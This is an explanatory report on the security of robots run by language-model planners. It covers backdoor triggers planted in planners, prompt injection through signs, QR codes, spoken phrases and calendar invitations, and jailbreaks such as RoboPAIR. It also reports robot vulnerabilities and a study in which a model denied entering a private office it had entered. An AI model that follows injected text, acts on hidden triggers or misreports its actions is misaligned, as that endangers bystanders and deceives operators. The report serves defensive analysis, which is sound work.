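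One soft prompt can hold many triggers. In a test with 20 triggers, the least reliable worked 98.1% of the time, and other words set off the harmful plan in only 1.6% of cases. An owner who found and filtered out one trigger would still be exposed to the other 19. Al Nahian and colleagues argue that having many triggers should also defeat scanners that try to work backwards to a single one. Their argument is plausible, but they left a formal study of defences to later work, which now includes a plan checker called PROTEA.

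The researchers also put an attacked planner on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base. Patel (2026), in *Hidden Trigger Words Can Make AI-Controlled Robots Misbehave, Researchers Warn*, describes how a trigger redirected the robot from cutting a plastic apple to making the same motion on a model hand. This showed that the robot could carry out such a plan, but no success rate was reported. The measured results come from household tasks and open models with at most about 8 billion parameters, so they may not apply to the much larger models that companies now offer.

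MuTRAP's attacker must first supply the training data or do the training, and later get a trigger word into a request. Patel quotes one of the researchers, Adnan Siraj Rakin, who considers the first step realistic because many robotics companies don't train their own language models and may turn to a third party with expertise in kitchens or warehouses, or with the necessary computers. The second step could be difficult in a warehouse where only the staff can give the robot instructions. To trigger TrojanRobot, the attacker only needs to put an object in front of the camera.

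Similar work exists for models that output movements directly. *TrapVLA* (2026) uses text triggers to make a vision-language-action model fail in a way the attacker chose beforehand. Further training on clean data may not remove such behaviour, as Zhou and colleagues found with visual triggers. In all these studies, researchers planted the triggers, so the results show what a malicious supplier could do but not how many have done it.

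### What a signature proves

The usual defense against tampered updates and model files is to accept only signed ones. The supplier computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint that will almost certainly change if the file does, and signs it with a private key. The robot recomputes the hash and checks the signature against it. If the check succeeds, someone who had the private key signed exactly this file.

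That helps a lot with updates. A sound signature check would have closed the gap in Unitree's protection, because an altered package would no longer match its signature and the attacker couldn't make a valid new one. It would also expose a fake SROS 2 package passed off as official. But if the engineer had chosen to trust the malicious distributor, the distributor's own signature would be valid. An attacker inside a build farm might also get a bad package signed with the official key.

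In the QCar2 experiment, cryptographic credentials helped the attacker. The car accepted the forged messages only because they came with genuine credentials.

A model's supplier may be the attacker, or may have unknowingly trained the model on data that somebody else poisoned. In both cases, the supplier's signature on the file is valid. The signature will help investigators trace the model's origin after an accident, but it doesn't show how the model will behave when somebody puts a trigger object, such as a yellow CD, on the table.

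Safer file formats have the same limitation. Loading a pickled model can run code contained in the file. Safetensors prevents this by storing only the model's numbers and a description of them, but those numbers still determine every plan or movement the model produces.

Signing a model after thorough testing is good practice because it ensures that the robot runs the file the owner tested, but the tests may have missed a trigger. Each of MuTRAP's triggers was a pair of word fragments. A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 fragments has 2.5 billion possible pairs, and trying them all at one a second would take about 79 years. A scanner may be able to search without trying every pair, but it would have to find every trigger. There is no comparable list of all the objects that could set off TrojanRobot.

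The owner also has to sign more than the model's weights. In the stronger version of TrojanRobot, the harmful part is the module's standing instructions, which a signature on the weights wouldn't cover. If the supplier runs the module as an online service, which Wang and colleagues consider a realistic way to deliver it, the owner doesn't receive a file to test or sign. A certificate can show that the robot has connected to the supplier's real server, but not what is running there.

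## Data that is read as instructions: language models as planners

A safe message format can stop a sentence from starting a program on the robot, but the robot's planner may still follow the sentence as an instruction. For example, a supplier with no authority over the robot could print a command on a crate label, and a language model that reads the label may follow it. This is called prompt injection. The attacker only needs to get words or images in front of the model, and doesn't need a flaw in the network, the operating system or the file format.

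### Why a planner can take a label for an order

The formula plan = G(instruction, observations) makes it look as if a planner has two separate inputs. A language model has only one. Software cuts all the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and converts images into similar units. It then joins everything into one long sequence:

x = safety rules + worker's request + stock record + camera image + earlier steps

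The model calculates how likely each token is to come next, given x. It chooses one, adds it to the sequence and repeats until the plan is finished. Any part of x can affect any part of the plan, and the model processes the owner's safety rules the same way it processes the writing on a crate.

Databases once had a similar problem. Websites pasted visitors' text into database commands, so a visitor could type something that the database would run as part of the command. Programmers largely solved this by sending the command and the visitor's text separately, so that the database never interprets the text. A planner can't work that way because it has to interpret what it sees, including writing such as a "wet floor" sign, which should make the robot slow down.

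Developers mark where the system prompt (the owner's standing instructions), the user's request and other material begin, and they train models to give the system prompt priority. This helps, but the model learns that priority from examples, and nothing in its computation prevents words in a camera image from changing the robot's plan.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes a compiler on a shared commercial computer. The compiler had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The directory also held the company's billing records. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the billing records.

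A confused deputy is a program that uses its authority on behalf of someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's compiler worked as its programmers intended. It had some permissions from the company and others from the user, and it had no way to distinguish which it was using when it opened the file.

The warehouse's planner is in much the same position. It can move the arm because the fleet software carries out its plans, but the supplier who prints the labels can't. If a label changes the plan, the arm does what the supplier wants with the warehouse's authority. Authentication and authorisation don't catch this, because the plan comes from the cloud provider, which is allowed to send plans.

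Hardy's remedy was for the user to pass a permission along with the file name, so that the compiler could write only where the user could. For a robot, the equivalent would be to give each step of a plan only the rights of whoever asked for it. This is harder for a robot than for the compiler, which received the file name in a known place. A language model combines everyone's words before it produces the first step, so it may be unclear whose words led to that step.

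### A hostile instruction from a user

Nagaraja and colleagues trace three routes to unsafe movement. The shortest starts when a malicious user, or someone with a stolen login, types a task.

1. The user interface checks that the request is well formed. It can't judge what the user intends.
2. The prompt builder adds the safety rules, notes on the current task and a description of the scene.
3. The edge server sends the combined prompt to the cloud model.
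4. If the hostile instruction outweighs the safety rules, the model returns an unsafe plan, such as a route into a restricted area.
5. The orchestrator matches each step to a skill on the robot's list and sends the commands.
6. The robot carries them out.

For this attack to work, the instruction has to get in, the model has to produce an unsafe plan, and every later check has to miss it. In terms of probability:

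P(unsafe movement) = P(instruction gets in) × P(unsafe plan, if it gets in) × P(no check stops the plan)

For an authorised user, the first term is 1. The last term is also 1 in this design because nothing independently checks the plan. Nagaraja and colleagues call this the absence of a "semantic firewall". The only remaining defence is the model's training, which a hostile instruction is meant to defeat.

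In 2024, Robey and colleagues demonstrated this route on real robots with RoboPAIR, which automates jailbreaking, or getting a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. One language model writes a request, the robot's model answers, and another model scores the answer to help improve the next request. The researchers had full access to Dolphins, a model for self-driving cars, and partial access to the software of a wheeled Clearpath Jackal that used GPT-4o as its planner. They could only exchange messages with the third target, the GPT-3.5 model used by a Unitree Go2 robot dog. The University of Pennsylvania's *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* reports that RoboPAIR subverted all three, and Robey and colleagues give success rates that often reached 100%.

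BadRobot, from the same year, attacked several robotic systems, partly through spoken commands. It exploited three weaknesses: a misleading context could get a model to drop its rules, a harmless-sounding description could hide a harmful act, and, most important for robots, a model could refuse in words but still output the harmful action.

The models in those studies are now old, but newer ones have a simpler problem. In September 2026, Robocurve, which publishes tests of AI-controlled robots, released the RoboHarm benchmark. It gave three models control of real two-armed robots and asked them directly, without any jailbreak, to do five dangerous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports only 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of them from one model refusing one task. If Robocurve divided the trials evenly, each model attempted each task 20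 times, so that model refused that task every time.

One of the three models, MolmoAct2, is built to output movements and may have had no way to refuse. Without it, there were still at most 22 refusals in 200 trials. *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* (Downing, 2026) gives a figure that is hard to reconcile with this count, since 22 refusals leave at most 278 attempts in 300 trials, or 93%. Some trials may have included both an attempt and a refusal.

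*Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026) found that current models' refusals of unsafe tasks in text did not carry over to controlling a robot. The study compared several ways of presenting five such tasks. In text, researchers asked for step-by-step instructions, or told the model that it controlled a robot and asked for its plan. In other tests, the model wrote a program for the robot without seeing any images, or watched through cameras and directed the grippers turn by turn.

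Six models were tested in both the simulated and the real versions. The simulation ran only five trials per combination of model, task and method of control. A model that refuses half the time would still comply in all five trials about 3% of the time, so the result for a single combination means little. The pooled results are more reliable.

None of these newer tests involves prompt injection, because the robot's legitimate user gave the orders. They are still relevant to the user route, because an attacker with a stolen login may not need clever wording.

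### Text in front of a camera

An attacker can reach the cloud model without a login by putting a sign or printed image where a camera will see it. In the design that Nagaraja and colleagues analyse, vision software on the edge server turns the picture into a description of the scene that includes the attacker's words. The prompt builder copies this description into the prompt, the cloud model treats the attacker's words as an instruction, and the resulting plan goes to the robot.

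Nagaraja and colleagues call the property behind this "cross-modal translation", meaning that something enters the system as a picture and reaches the planner as language. In an older robot, a deceptive picture could make the vision software mistake one object for another, which could be dangerous, but it couldn't give the robot a new task. Many planners now accept images directly, without a written description, but the problem remains.

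Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues tested such signs systematically in *CHAI* (2026), first released in 2025. Their method automatically searches for wording that changes a model's decision, then places the words on a sign in the scene. The attack exploits vision-language models' ability to interpret language in images, according to the abstract in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026). The tests covered emergency landing by drones, self-driving, tracking objects from the air, and a real robotic vehicle. The first three mostly used simulated or recorded scenes.

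The highest success rate was 92%. Burbano and colleagues also found that models prioritized text in the scene over safety. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI-enabled robots* (2026) calls the work the first academic exploration of this kind of attack on robots and vehicles.

Removing all text from images before they reach the planner would also remove text it needs. Burbano and colleagues point out that a car has to read stop signs. It would need to know which signs are legitimate, and a list of approved locations wouldn't be enough because some signs move. Similarly, the warehouse robot needs to read "shelf 14" and "this side up", but the supplier who prints "this side up" could also print an instruction that the planner might follow.

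At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team called BT6 demonstrated attacks on a Unitree Go2 using only its camera and microphone. The planners were Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0. According to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, phrases spoken near the robot entered the model's context and led the robot to behave more aggressively. In another demonstration, the robot's behaviour changed markedly after it read a QR code containing instructions to approach a person and jump.

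BT6 described three kinds of failure: the robot may move in a way that conflicts with its task or safety requirements, it may take commands from the attacker's words instead of from the operator, or it may ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next. The last is especially worrying because an operator who notices the problem might not be able to correct it by talking to the planner. Antipov's account doesn't give the number of attempts, so the demonstration is good evidence that the attack can work but little evidence of how often it does.

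VicOne showed a similar attack in Taiwan, iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* reported in June 2026. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart shape when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to strike a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. They then placed a flyer with combat-related words in large bold type over part of the woman's picture, and the dog threw punches.

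This is weaker evidence because VicOne trained the model itself and sells protection against such attacks. The dog also had only two responses to choose from in the demonstration, so the flyer may have caused a vision error by making the picture look more like the "boxer" category, without the model processing the words as an instruction.

An attacker can also leave instructions out altogether and give the planner false facts. Robocurve's RoboSpoof study did this with five current models, which controlled a real two-armed robot through three cameras. Antipov (2026), in *Одно мутное пятно на камере — и робот с ИИ хватается за нож*, describes five tasks that each model should have refused, including stabbing an object that turned out to be a baby doll and serving someone a drink from a bottle marked as bleach. The researchers ran 300 trials in each of three conditions:

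| What the cameras showed | Trials with a harmful attempt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The real scene | 81 of 300 | 27% |
| The real scene, blurred | 263 of 300 | 88% |
| A false scene, such as an apple in place of the doll | 291 of 300 | 97% |

With blurred images, Gemini 4 Argon attempted the harmful tasks in 45% of trials and the other four models in 97% to 100%. With false images, even Gemini attempted them in 85%. The bottles were empty and the electrical socket was not live. A separate AI model judged the attempts, and nobody checked where the objects ended up, so the percentages measure what the models decided to do, not how often someone would have been hurt.

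The false images would probably have fooled many people too, so cutting what looks like an apple is hard to call a planning error. The blurred images are a clearer failure, because the models detected that the images were unclear and produced plans anyway. Preventing prompt injection would not fix this, because a model that never mistook a label for an order would still make harmful plans if someone interfered with the camera or the lens was dirty.

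### A document that the edge server never sees

Hostile text can also come from an outside service that the cloud model consults through the provider's tools. In an example from Nagaraja and colleagues, a compromised knowledge base contains a false notice that a new site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in part of the building.

The edge server sends an ordinary request. The model queries the service, reads the false policy and takes it into account, so the plan it returns may leave out the usual precautions. The edge server has no record that the model consulted anything. Nagaraja and colleagues call this an "unmediated boundary crossing", because nothing belonging to the owner stands between the outside document and the planner.

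Data can also leak by the same route. The prompt typically contains the robot's task, a description of the building and the safety rules, and a hostile document could induce the model to include some of this in its next query to a service that the attacker runs. If the owner's software saves the model's conclusions for later tasks, the false policy could keep affecting plans after someone has corrected the document.

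No published attack seems to have reached a robot by this exact route, but researchers have done something similar to a smart home. Engadget's *Researchers hacked Google Gemini to take control of a smart home* describes how they hid instructions in Google Calendar invitations. When the user asked Gemini to summarize the calendar and then thanked it, the hidden instructions made Google's home assistant open windows or turn off lights. As in the robot example, the text reached the model through the provider's own services, and the user had asked for something harmless.

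The comparison isn't perfect, because the calendar belonged to the user, who could have opened it and read the invitation, while the warehouse's operator may never learn which documents its planner reads. The researchers told Google before publishing. Engadget describes such attacks as "exceedingly rare" but difficult to defend against.

### Changing the prompt or the reply

Some attackers can alter the planner's messages without placing anything in the scene. The survey *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026) describes a study of a vacuum robot that consulted a language model in the cloud. An attacker on the network between them tried changing the sensor data and requests sent to the model so that it would output the wrong action. The attacker also tried changing the model's correct answers on their way back to the robot, for instance by replacing a safe command to stop cleaning.

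An attacker who changes the request can only influence the model, which may still produce a safe plan, but one who changes the reply controls the command the robot receives, however well the developers trained the model. An encrypted connection on which the robot verifies the provider's identity should prevent an outsider on the network from doing either, but it would not stop someone who had taken over a computer at either end.

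An attacker may also be able to rewrite the model's standing instructions, known as the system prompt. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (2026) examined a Reachy Mini Lite, a small desktop robot from Pollen Robotics whose conversation app runs on a Windows computer and uses a language model in the cloud. When the owner started the app with its settings page switched on, any device on the same network could replace the system prompt without logging in. The new prompt took effect immediately and could survive a restart, and the app had no way to notify the operator.

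This was an ordinary missing login, like the ones in the Vision 60 robot, but it undermines a defence against prompt injection. The model is trained to give the system prompt priority, so if an attacker writes that prompt, the model gives priority to the attacker's instructions.

### Should a robot ever trust the provider's plan?

Lynch and Harang (2025), in *From Prompts to Pwns*, advise developers to assume that attackers may control the language model behind an AI agent, and to be very careful about which tools it can use. They work on Nvidia's AI red team, which attacks the company's own systems to find weaknesses. The case for applying the same rule to a robot's cloud planner goes roughly like this:

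1. Some of what the planner reads comes from people who have no right to instruct the robot.
2. The planner can't reliably prevent that material from changing the plan.
3. The edge server can't tell from a plan whether this has happened.
4. An unsafe plan can cause harm that nobody can undo.
5. Therefore, the edge server should treat every plan as untrusted and check what it would make the robot do.

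In the warehouse, outsiders supply some of the planner's input, because they print the labels and write the product descriptions. They may supply none to an arm in a locked room that handles unmarked parts for a single operator, with the provider's search tools switched off. But owners can easily overlook a source of input. For example, a Reachy Mini's owner probably didn't expect everyone on the Wi-Fi to be able to write the system prompt.

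The claim that the planner can't keep such material out rests on CHAI, the robot-dog demonstrations, and the fact that the planner's priorities come from training. The evidence is fairly strong for older models but weaker for the newest planners, because the Black Hat demonstration included no success rates.

An edge server can recognise a plan to drive into a wall as bad, whatever caused it. Plans that are physically safe but serve the wrong person are harder to judge. Taking a crate to the loading dock is an ordinary job if the supervisor asked for it, but may be theft if the instruction came from a label. A collision check can't distinguish the two, so the edge server also has to compare the plan with the original request.

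How much irreversible harm a plan can do depends on the robot. A small humanoid that picks the wrong dance move does no lasting harm, but a warehouse arm can break someone's wrist. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *From bits to atoms* that filters on a model's text don't check whether an action stays within the limits of the hardware or the surroundings, and that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement.

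Evidence that doesn't involve attackers also supports this conclusion. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's five latest generally available models in six everyday scenarios. The models had almost no trouble when the scenarios were described in text, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when they controlled a simulated robot in the same situations. Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations, and Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office in 62 of 100, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the scenarios to bring out failures, so these rates are not estimates of how often such failures would happen in a home. But if a planner can make dangerous plans with nobody interfering, its plans are worth checking even where injection is impossible.

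The argument therefore holds for most robots that can hurt someone, though "untrusted" has to mean that the edge server checks the plan rather than refusing it. Researchers quoted in King's College London's *Robots powered by popular AI models risk encouraging discrimination and violence* take a compatible view, that language models shouldn't be the only systems controlling a physical robot.

### Better models and shorter lists of skills

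One reply is that newer models resist injection better, so the problem will fade. Models do differ, as Gemini's lower rate on blurred images shows, and developers have a strong commercial reason to improve. But an attacker who can try repeatedly needs only one success. If each attempt works with probability p, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 1% success rate and 100 attempts, the chance of at least one success is about 63%. The formula assumes that the attempts are independent. Identical labels wouldn't be, but a supplier can print different ones. An attacker can also rent the same cloud model, practise in private and use only the wording that worked. A low average success rate in a published test may therefore be a poor estimate of the rate for the best wording an attacker can find.

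More resistant models could still help a lot. If the success rate of attacks fell from 90% to 1%, most casual attempts would fail, and warehouse staff would have time to notice a strange label before one succeeded. That is a good reason to prefer a resistant model, but not to drop the checks.

Another reply, and a strong one, is that a planner limited to a few safe skills can do little harm even if an attacker writes its plans. Guo and Li's small humanoid can only perform motions from a fixed list, so a hostile plan can at worst put those motions in a bad order. A warehouse robot whose planner can only choose a shelf and a crate is much safer than one whose planner writes programs.

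However, a short list of skills can produce many plans, and whether a skill is safe depends on where and when the robot uses it. Suppose the planner can only send the robot to one of 200 places, have it grasp one of 1,000 kinds of object and put that object down at one of the 200 places. That makes 40 million possible errands. Nearly all are harmless, but a few would leave cleaning fluid on a food-packing table or a pallet in front of a fire exit.

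The maker's list may also contain entries that shouldn't be there. According to Antipov, BT6 found that the Go2's firmware included a skill for attacking people and a command to turn off obstacle avoidance. An owner who limits the planner to that list should therefore read it first.

The software around the model also has to enforce the limit. In *Skynet Starter Kit*, a Chaos Computer Club talk from December 2025, researchers describe jailbreaking the language agent on a Unitree humanoid with a single spoken or typed sentence. They then ran their own code with full administrator rights, which no list of skills would have included. Such a list doesn't protect the robot if the planner's text can reach a component that runs it as code.

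Restricting a planner can also make it less useful. In Toropov's tests, GPT-6 Astra did far worse when choosing among preset motions than when steering the robot from camera images. If that pattern holds more widely, owners will feel pressure to give planners more freedom, and short lists of skills will become less common as models improve.

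## From an accepted command to a physical movement

Suppose the warehouse robot has accepted the command "drive to table 3 and put the crate down" from a genuine sender who had permission to give it, and no label has altered the plan. The robot still has to turn those words into currents in its motors. The checks along the way mostly test whether it can make the movement rather than whether it should.

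### From a skill to a motor current

A command typically passes through four steps inside the robot. (The motion planner in the table is ordinary geometry software, not the language model in the cloud.)

| Step | What it does | What it usually checks | What its designers assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill library | Finds the program for "drive to" or "put down" | The skill exists and table 3 is on the map | Somebody has a good reason for the request |
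| Motion planner | Works out a path for the wheels or the arm | Joint limits, and collisions with known objects | The map is current and the crate is the size on record |
| Joint controller | Makes each joint or wheel follow the path | Position, speed and acceleration | The path is clear |
| Motor drive | Supplies current to the motor | Current, voltage and temperature | The requested force is the right one |

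Franka Robotics makes an arm that researchers can control from their own computers, and it publishes the exact limits. For a commanded joint position q, Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* requires:

- q_min < q < q_max
- −v_max < speed < v_max
- −a_max < acceleration < a_max
- −j_max < jerk < j_max, where jerk is how fast the acceleration changes

If a program commands torques instead, the arm limits how quickly they may change. Franka Robotics says the arm aborts the motion immediately if any of these conditions is broken. The arm also stops if one command differs too much from the last, which Franka Robotics says can result from a jump in the user's code or lost network packets. These checks will stop a crude attack that demands an impossible movement, but none accounts for people nearby.

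A vision-language-action model often skips the first two steps, so there may be no planned path to test for collisions. Unless the robot's builder adds a separate collision check, the robot relies entirely on the model to avoid the packing table.

An attacker can also enter the chain lower down. Feng and colleagues warn that an attacker who takes over a low-level motor controller could override the commands from above and disable the drive's own limits. Collision avoidance in the motion planner would then be useless, because the motors would no longer follow the planner's path.

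### Valid commands and safe ones

A command is valid if it has the right form and the robot is physically able to carry it out. It is safe if carrying it out now won't hurt anyone or break anything. The two depend on different things:

- valid = f(command, robot)
- safe = f(command, robot, surroundings, time)

Swinging the arm half a metre to the left at one metre per second is harmless in an empty aisle, but may break the wrist of a packer standing beside the robot. The joint controller and the motor drive handle both cases identically, because neither receives any information about the packer.

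The motion planner checks a path against the robot's most recent record of its surroundings. If the packer steps into the way two seconds after the planner approves the path, the path still counts as valid, so the robot has to keep checking for obstacles while it moves.

Checking each task on its own isn't enough either. *Not an Accident* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed on a real humanoid robot that two individually legitimate tasks can together lead to a collision, despite software designed to prevent one.

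### A message that became a program on the Unitree Go2

All these checks are designed for a network that delivers only commands, but on some versions of the Unitree Go2 robot dog, the network could also deliver programs. Owners could attach a program to a button on the robot's handheld controller, and the software that received these programs over DDS required neither authentication nor authorisation. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-27509*, published in February 2026, anyone on the robot's local network could therefore supply one. When somebody pressed the button, the program ran with full administrator rights, and it stayed on the robot after a restart.

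The button press offered little protection, since the person holding the controller had no reason to suspect that its function had changed. A program with administrator rights can act without requesting a skill from the library. It can probably send its own commands to the software that moves the legs, or change the settings that limit their movement. The public record describes code running on the robot but no test of dangerous movement.

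Olivier Laflamme and Ruikai Peng found the flaw, which VulnCheck rated 8.5 out of 10, and reported it in October 2025. According to *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026), Unitree then asked them to try the attack on a newer version, 1.1.11, which hid the exposed DDS topics. The attack no longer worked, but hiding the topics had not changed what the underlying code would accept. On the same day, they found another way to reach that code, through data stored by the phone app. That became a separate entry, CVE-2026-27510.

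Unitree released patches in version 1.1.13 on 24 February 2026 and introduced stricter reviews of programs that users upload to its marketplace. It also opened an official channel for reporting flaws. Laflamme praises Unitree's security team as prompt and professional, but did not retest a fix the company had announced in December.

The version for developers, called EDU, still had the original flaw in software version 1.1.11. Unitree told the researchers that it would probably not fix the flaw there because of the nature of the product, although this could change. Developers need to run their own programs on the robot, but it could require them to log in first instead of accepting programs from everyone on the network. Until it does, owners of the EDU version should keep it on a network with no untrusted devices. The developer version of Unitree's G1 humanoid has had a similar problem, described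 in VulnCheck's *Unitree G1 EDU 1.5.2 Unauthenticated RCE via DDS Bridge and Path Traversal*.

### An industrial arm in 2017

Researchers had shown years earlier that an attacker can change how a robot moves without changing its commands. *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* (Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues, 2017) examined an ABB IRB140, a six-jointed factory arm that works inside a cage. The researchers gained full control of its main computer over the network, then tried to make the arm less accurate, endanger its operator and damage the arm.

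To make the arm less accurate, the researchers halved the proportional gain in the first joint's PID controller, which sets how strongly the motor responds to the present error. When they then told the arm to move in a straight line, its path changed by less than 2 mm, which could still ruin a part, depending on the job. A review of the arm's program would have found nothing wrong, because the program was unchanged.

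To test safety, researchers modified the teach pendant, a handheld unit with a screen that operators use to run the arm. The screen then showed the motors off and the arm in manual mode when the motors were on and the arm was in automatic mode. An operator who believed the screen might have walked into the cage.

The pendant's emergency stop button still had its own wiring to a safety board, made mostly of simple circuits and relays that users couldn't reprogram. Quarta and colleagues did not report defeating it. But the button helps only if someone presses it in time, and an operator who thinks the motors are off has no reason to press it. The researchers also found evidence that ABB's YuMi, a robot designed to work beside people without a cage, switched between manual and automatic mode in software. They could not test this because they had no YuMi.

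The evidence is weakest for the claim that the arm could be damaged. The researchers prepared false calibration settings that would drive the joints past their physical limits, but didn't start the arm with them because it might have broken. A lab technician who normally operated the arm looked at the settings and agreed that they would be destructive.

ABB patched or mitigated all the flaws, so the exact attack should not work on an updated controller. The more general design problem was that the arm's internal parts trusted one another, so whoever controlled the main computer could mislead the rest. The group's follow-up paper, *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory*, describes many factory devices as legacy systems that treat their components and networks as trusted.

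### Safety-rated controllers and emergency stops

A safety-rated controller is supposed to work even when everything described so far has failed. In a protective stop, a sensor such as a laser scanner or a light curtain (a row of light beams across an entrance) detects a person. The safety controller evaluates the signal and, in a conventional machine, opens heavy switches called contactors, which cut power to the motors. An emergency stop uses much the same equipment but begins with a person pressing a button, so safety engineers treat it as a backup to the automatic protection.

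Engineers certify such a system partly by estimating how often it would fail dangerously. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) cites a Siemens emergency stop with an estimated 7.35 × 10⁻⁹ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 15,500 years of continuous operation. The stop uses two contactors, so if one sticks, the other can still cut the power.

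That figure covers faults such as worn switches, but not the chance that an attacker reprograms the controller, which has been possible on some robots. MiR, which makes wheeled robots for warehouses and factories, used to ship them with default passwords on the safety controller. According to MiR's *PSA-007* (2021), an attacker on the robot's internal network could use those passwords to disable the emergency stop function. NVD's *CVE-2020-10276* adds that the robot would keep navigating normally, so people might not notice until it failed to stop for something in its way.

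MiR has given every robot shipped since June 2020 its own password, but owners of older robots have to change theirs. A warehouse with an older robot should check that the password has been changed before spending money on more elaborate security.

*Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) describes taking apart a UR3, a small arm from Universal Robots that can work beside people, and concludes that the chip running its safety logic was not suitable for safety-critical use. This finding casts doubt on the design of that series of arms, but it isn't evidence that any of them failed to stop.

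A robot's power supply matters too. The standard for machine stops distinguishes three categories:

- category 0 cuts the power immediately
- category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then cuts the power
- category 2 brings it to a controlled stop and leaves the power on

Cutting the power is usually safe for a wheeled robot whose brakes close without electricity, but a walking humanoid would fall over, perhaps onto the person the stop was meant to protect. The humanoid has to keep balancing, so its safe state depends on ordinary software that nobody has certified. Ding and colleagues at Siemens built a safety system around a Unitree G1 using certified sensors and a certified safety controller. They say they can't certify the whole chain because it ends with the robot's own balancing software.

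### Gentle mistakes, sharp tools and deceived sensors

Two kinds of limit allow robots to work close to people. Speed and separation monitoring slows the robot as someone approaches and stops it if they get too close. Power and force limiting keeps the force of any contact below what the affected part of the body can tolerate. If the safety controller is truly separate, these limits apply whether the dangerous command came from a bug, a stolen login or an instruction written on a crate.

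Scanners and force sensors don't help when a robot does the wrong thing with safe movements. *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026) describes hidden behaviours in models that controlled two industrial arms, a FANUC and an xArm 6. When a physical trigger was present, the arms put objects in the wrong place using physically normal movements. In a warehouse, a robot could put cleaning fluid in a food carton at a safe speed without setting off either kind of sensor.

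Tools are another gap. A force limit makes sense only for a known contact area, because the damage depends on pressure:

pressure = force ÷ area

A padded gripper that presses on 5 square centimetres of skin with a force of 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5 kg bag, exerts a pressure of 10 newtons per square centimetre. The same force through a tip of one square millimetre exerts 5,000 newtons per square centimetre. If the safety controller has no information about what the gripper is holding, it will apply the same force limit to a sponge and a screwdriver. A force limit also won't prevent the robot from scalding someone, because slowly pouring hot water takes hardly any force.

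The limits also depend on accurate measurements. Feng and colleagues describe how a laser aimed at a robot's scanner can create phantom objects or hide real ones. A phantom object usually causes only a needless stop, but a hidden person is much more dangerous. An attacker may not need a laser if the settings are unprotected. Quarta and colleagues warn that a false entry for the shape or weight of the arm or its load could make the arm apply more force than the safety limits allow. Redundant sensors help if they work in different ways, since an attack that disrupts a laser scanner may not affect a pressure-sensitive bumper.

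People also loosen the limits themselves. In a survey by Quarta and colleagues, about 30% of respondents found their robots' default safety measures too limiting for some uses, and 60% had needed to customise them, though these percentages are rough because only 20 people responded. Owners have a strong incentive to change the settings of a robot that keeps stopping for no good reason, and an attacker who can cause false alarms could exploit that.

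### How far a robot travels before it stops

A robot that receives a stop command late keeps moving until the command arrives, and then needs more distance to brake. If its speed is v, the delay is t and it brakes at a constant rate a, the total distance is:

d = vt + v² ÷ 2a

Suppose the warehouse robot drives at 1.5 m/s, a brisk walking pace, and brakes at 3 m/s². Braking alone takes 1.5² ÷ 6 = 0.375 m. The rest depends on where the decision to stop is made:

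| Source of the stop command | Delay | Distance before braking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| On board | 20 ms | 0.03 m | 0.405 m |
| Across a network | 300 ms | 0.45 m | 0.825 m |
| Across the same network during a one-second stall | 1,000 ms | 1.5 m | 1.875 m |

The 300-millisecond delay roughly doubles the stopping distance. With that delay, the robot could stop within 0.405 m only if it drove no faster than 0.9 m/s. An owner who left the stop decision to the cloud would therefore have to slow the robot by 40% to get the same protection.

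The person may also be moving. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.83 m before the robot comes to rest with an on-board stop, and 1.28 m with the networked stop. The starting gap must then be about 1.24 m with the on-board stop and 2.1 m with the networked stop, which is wider than many aisles. A heavy load or a wet floor would lengthen the braking distance in both cases.

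The speed of 1.6 m/s comes from ISO 13855, the standard for placing protective sensors. Its basic formula is:

S = K × T + C

S is the minimum distance between the sensor and the hazard, K is the speed at which a person approaches, T is the total stopping time, and C is an allowance for how far someone can reach in before the sensor detects them. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case T for their G1 humanoid at about 1.1 seconds, which gives an S of 1.76 m before adding C. The robot's cell measured only 3 m by 1.5 m.

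That estimate appears to use the measured radio delay of up to 39 milliseconds. If the stop message is lost and the robot has to wait for its 192-millisecond timeout, the same figures give a stopping time of nearly 1.3 seconds and a stopping distance of about 2 m.

Network delay made up less than half of that time. The humanoid took 0.3 to 1 second to come to a balanced standstill, so a faster connection would have helped only slightly. A short, reliable radio link on the site is also very different from a connection to a cloud model. Certified systems send stop signals over networks, but they set a time limit for every message and stop the robot if one doesn't arrive in time.

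The averages matter less than the worst case. A cloud provider may answer within 300 milliseconds almost every time and still take several seconds when its servers are busy, and it can't promise that a customer's internet connection will work at all. The robot therefore has to make certain decisions on board:

- keeping its balance and controlling its motors
- stopping for a person or an obstacle
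- enforcing its limits on speed and force
- deciding what to do when the connection fails

The cloud can choose which crate to fetch, and the edge server can decide which robot enters an aisle first, because the robot can still stop itself if either decision turns out badly. Remote systems may also request a stop or a lower speed limit. They shouldn't be able to raise the limit or cancel a stop that the robot's own sensors triggered.

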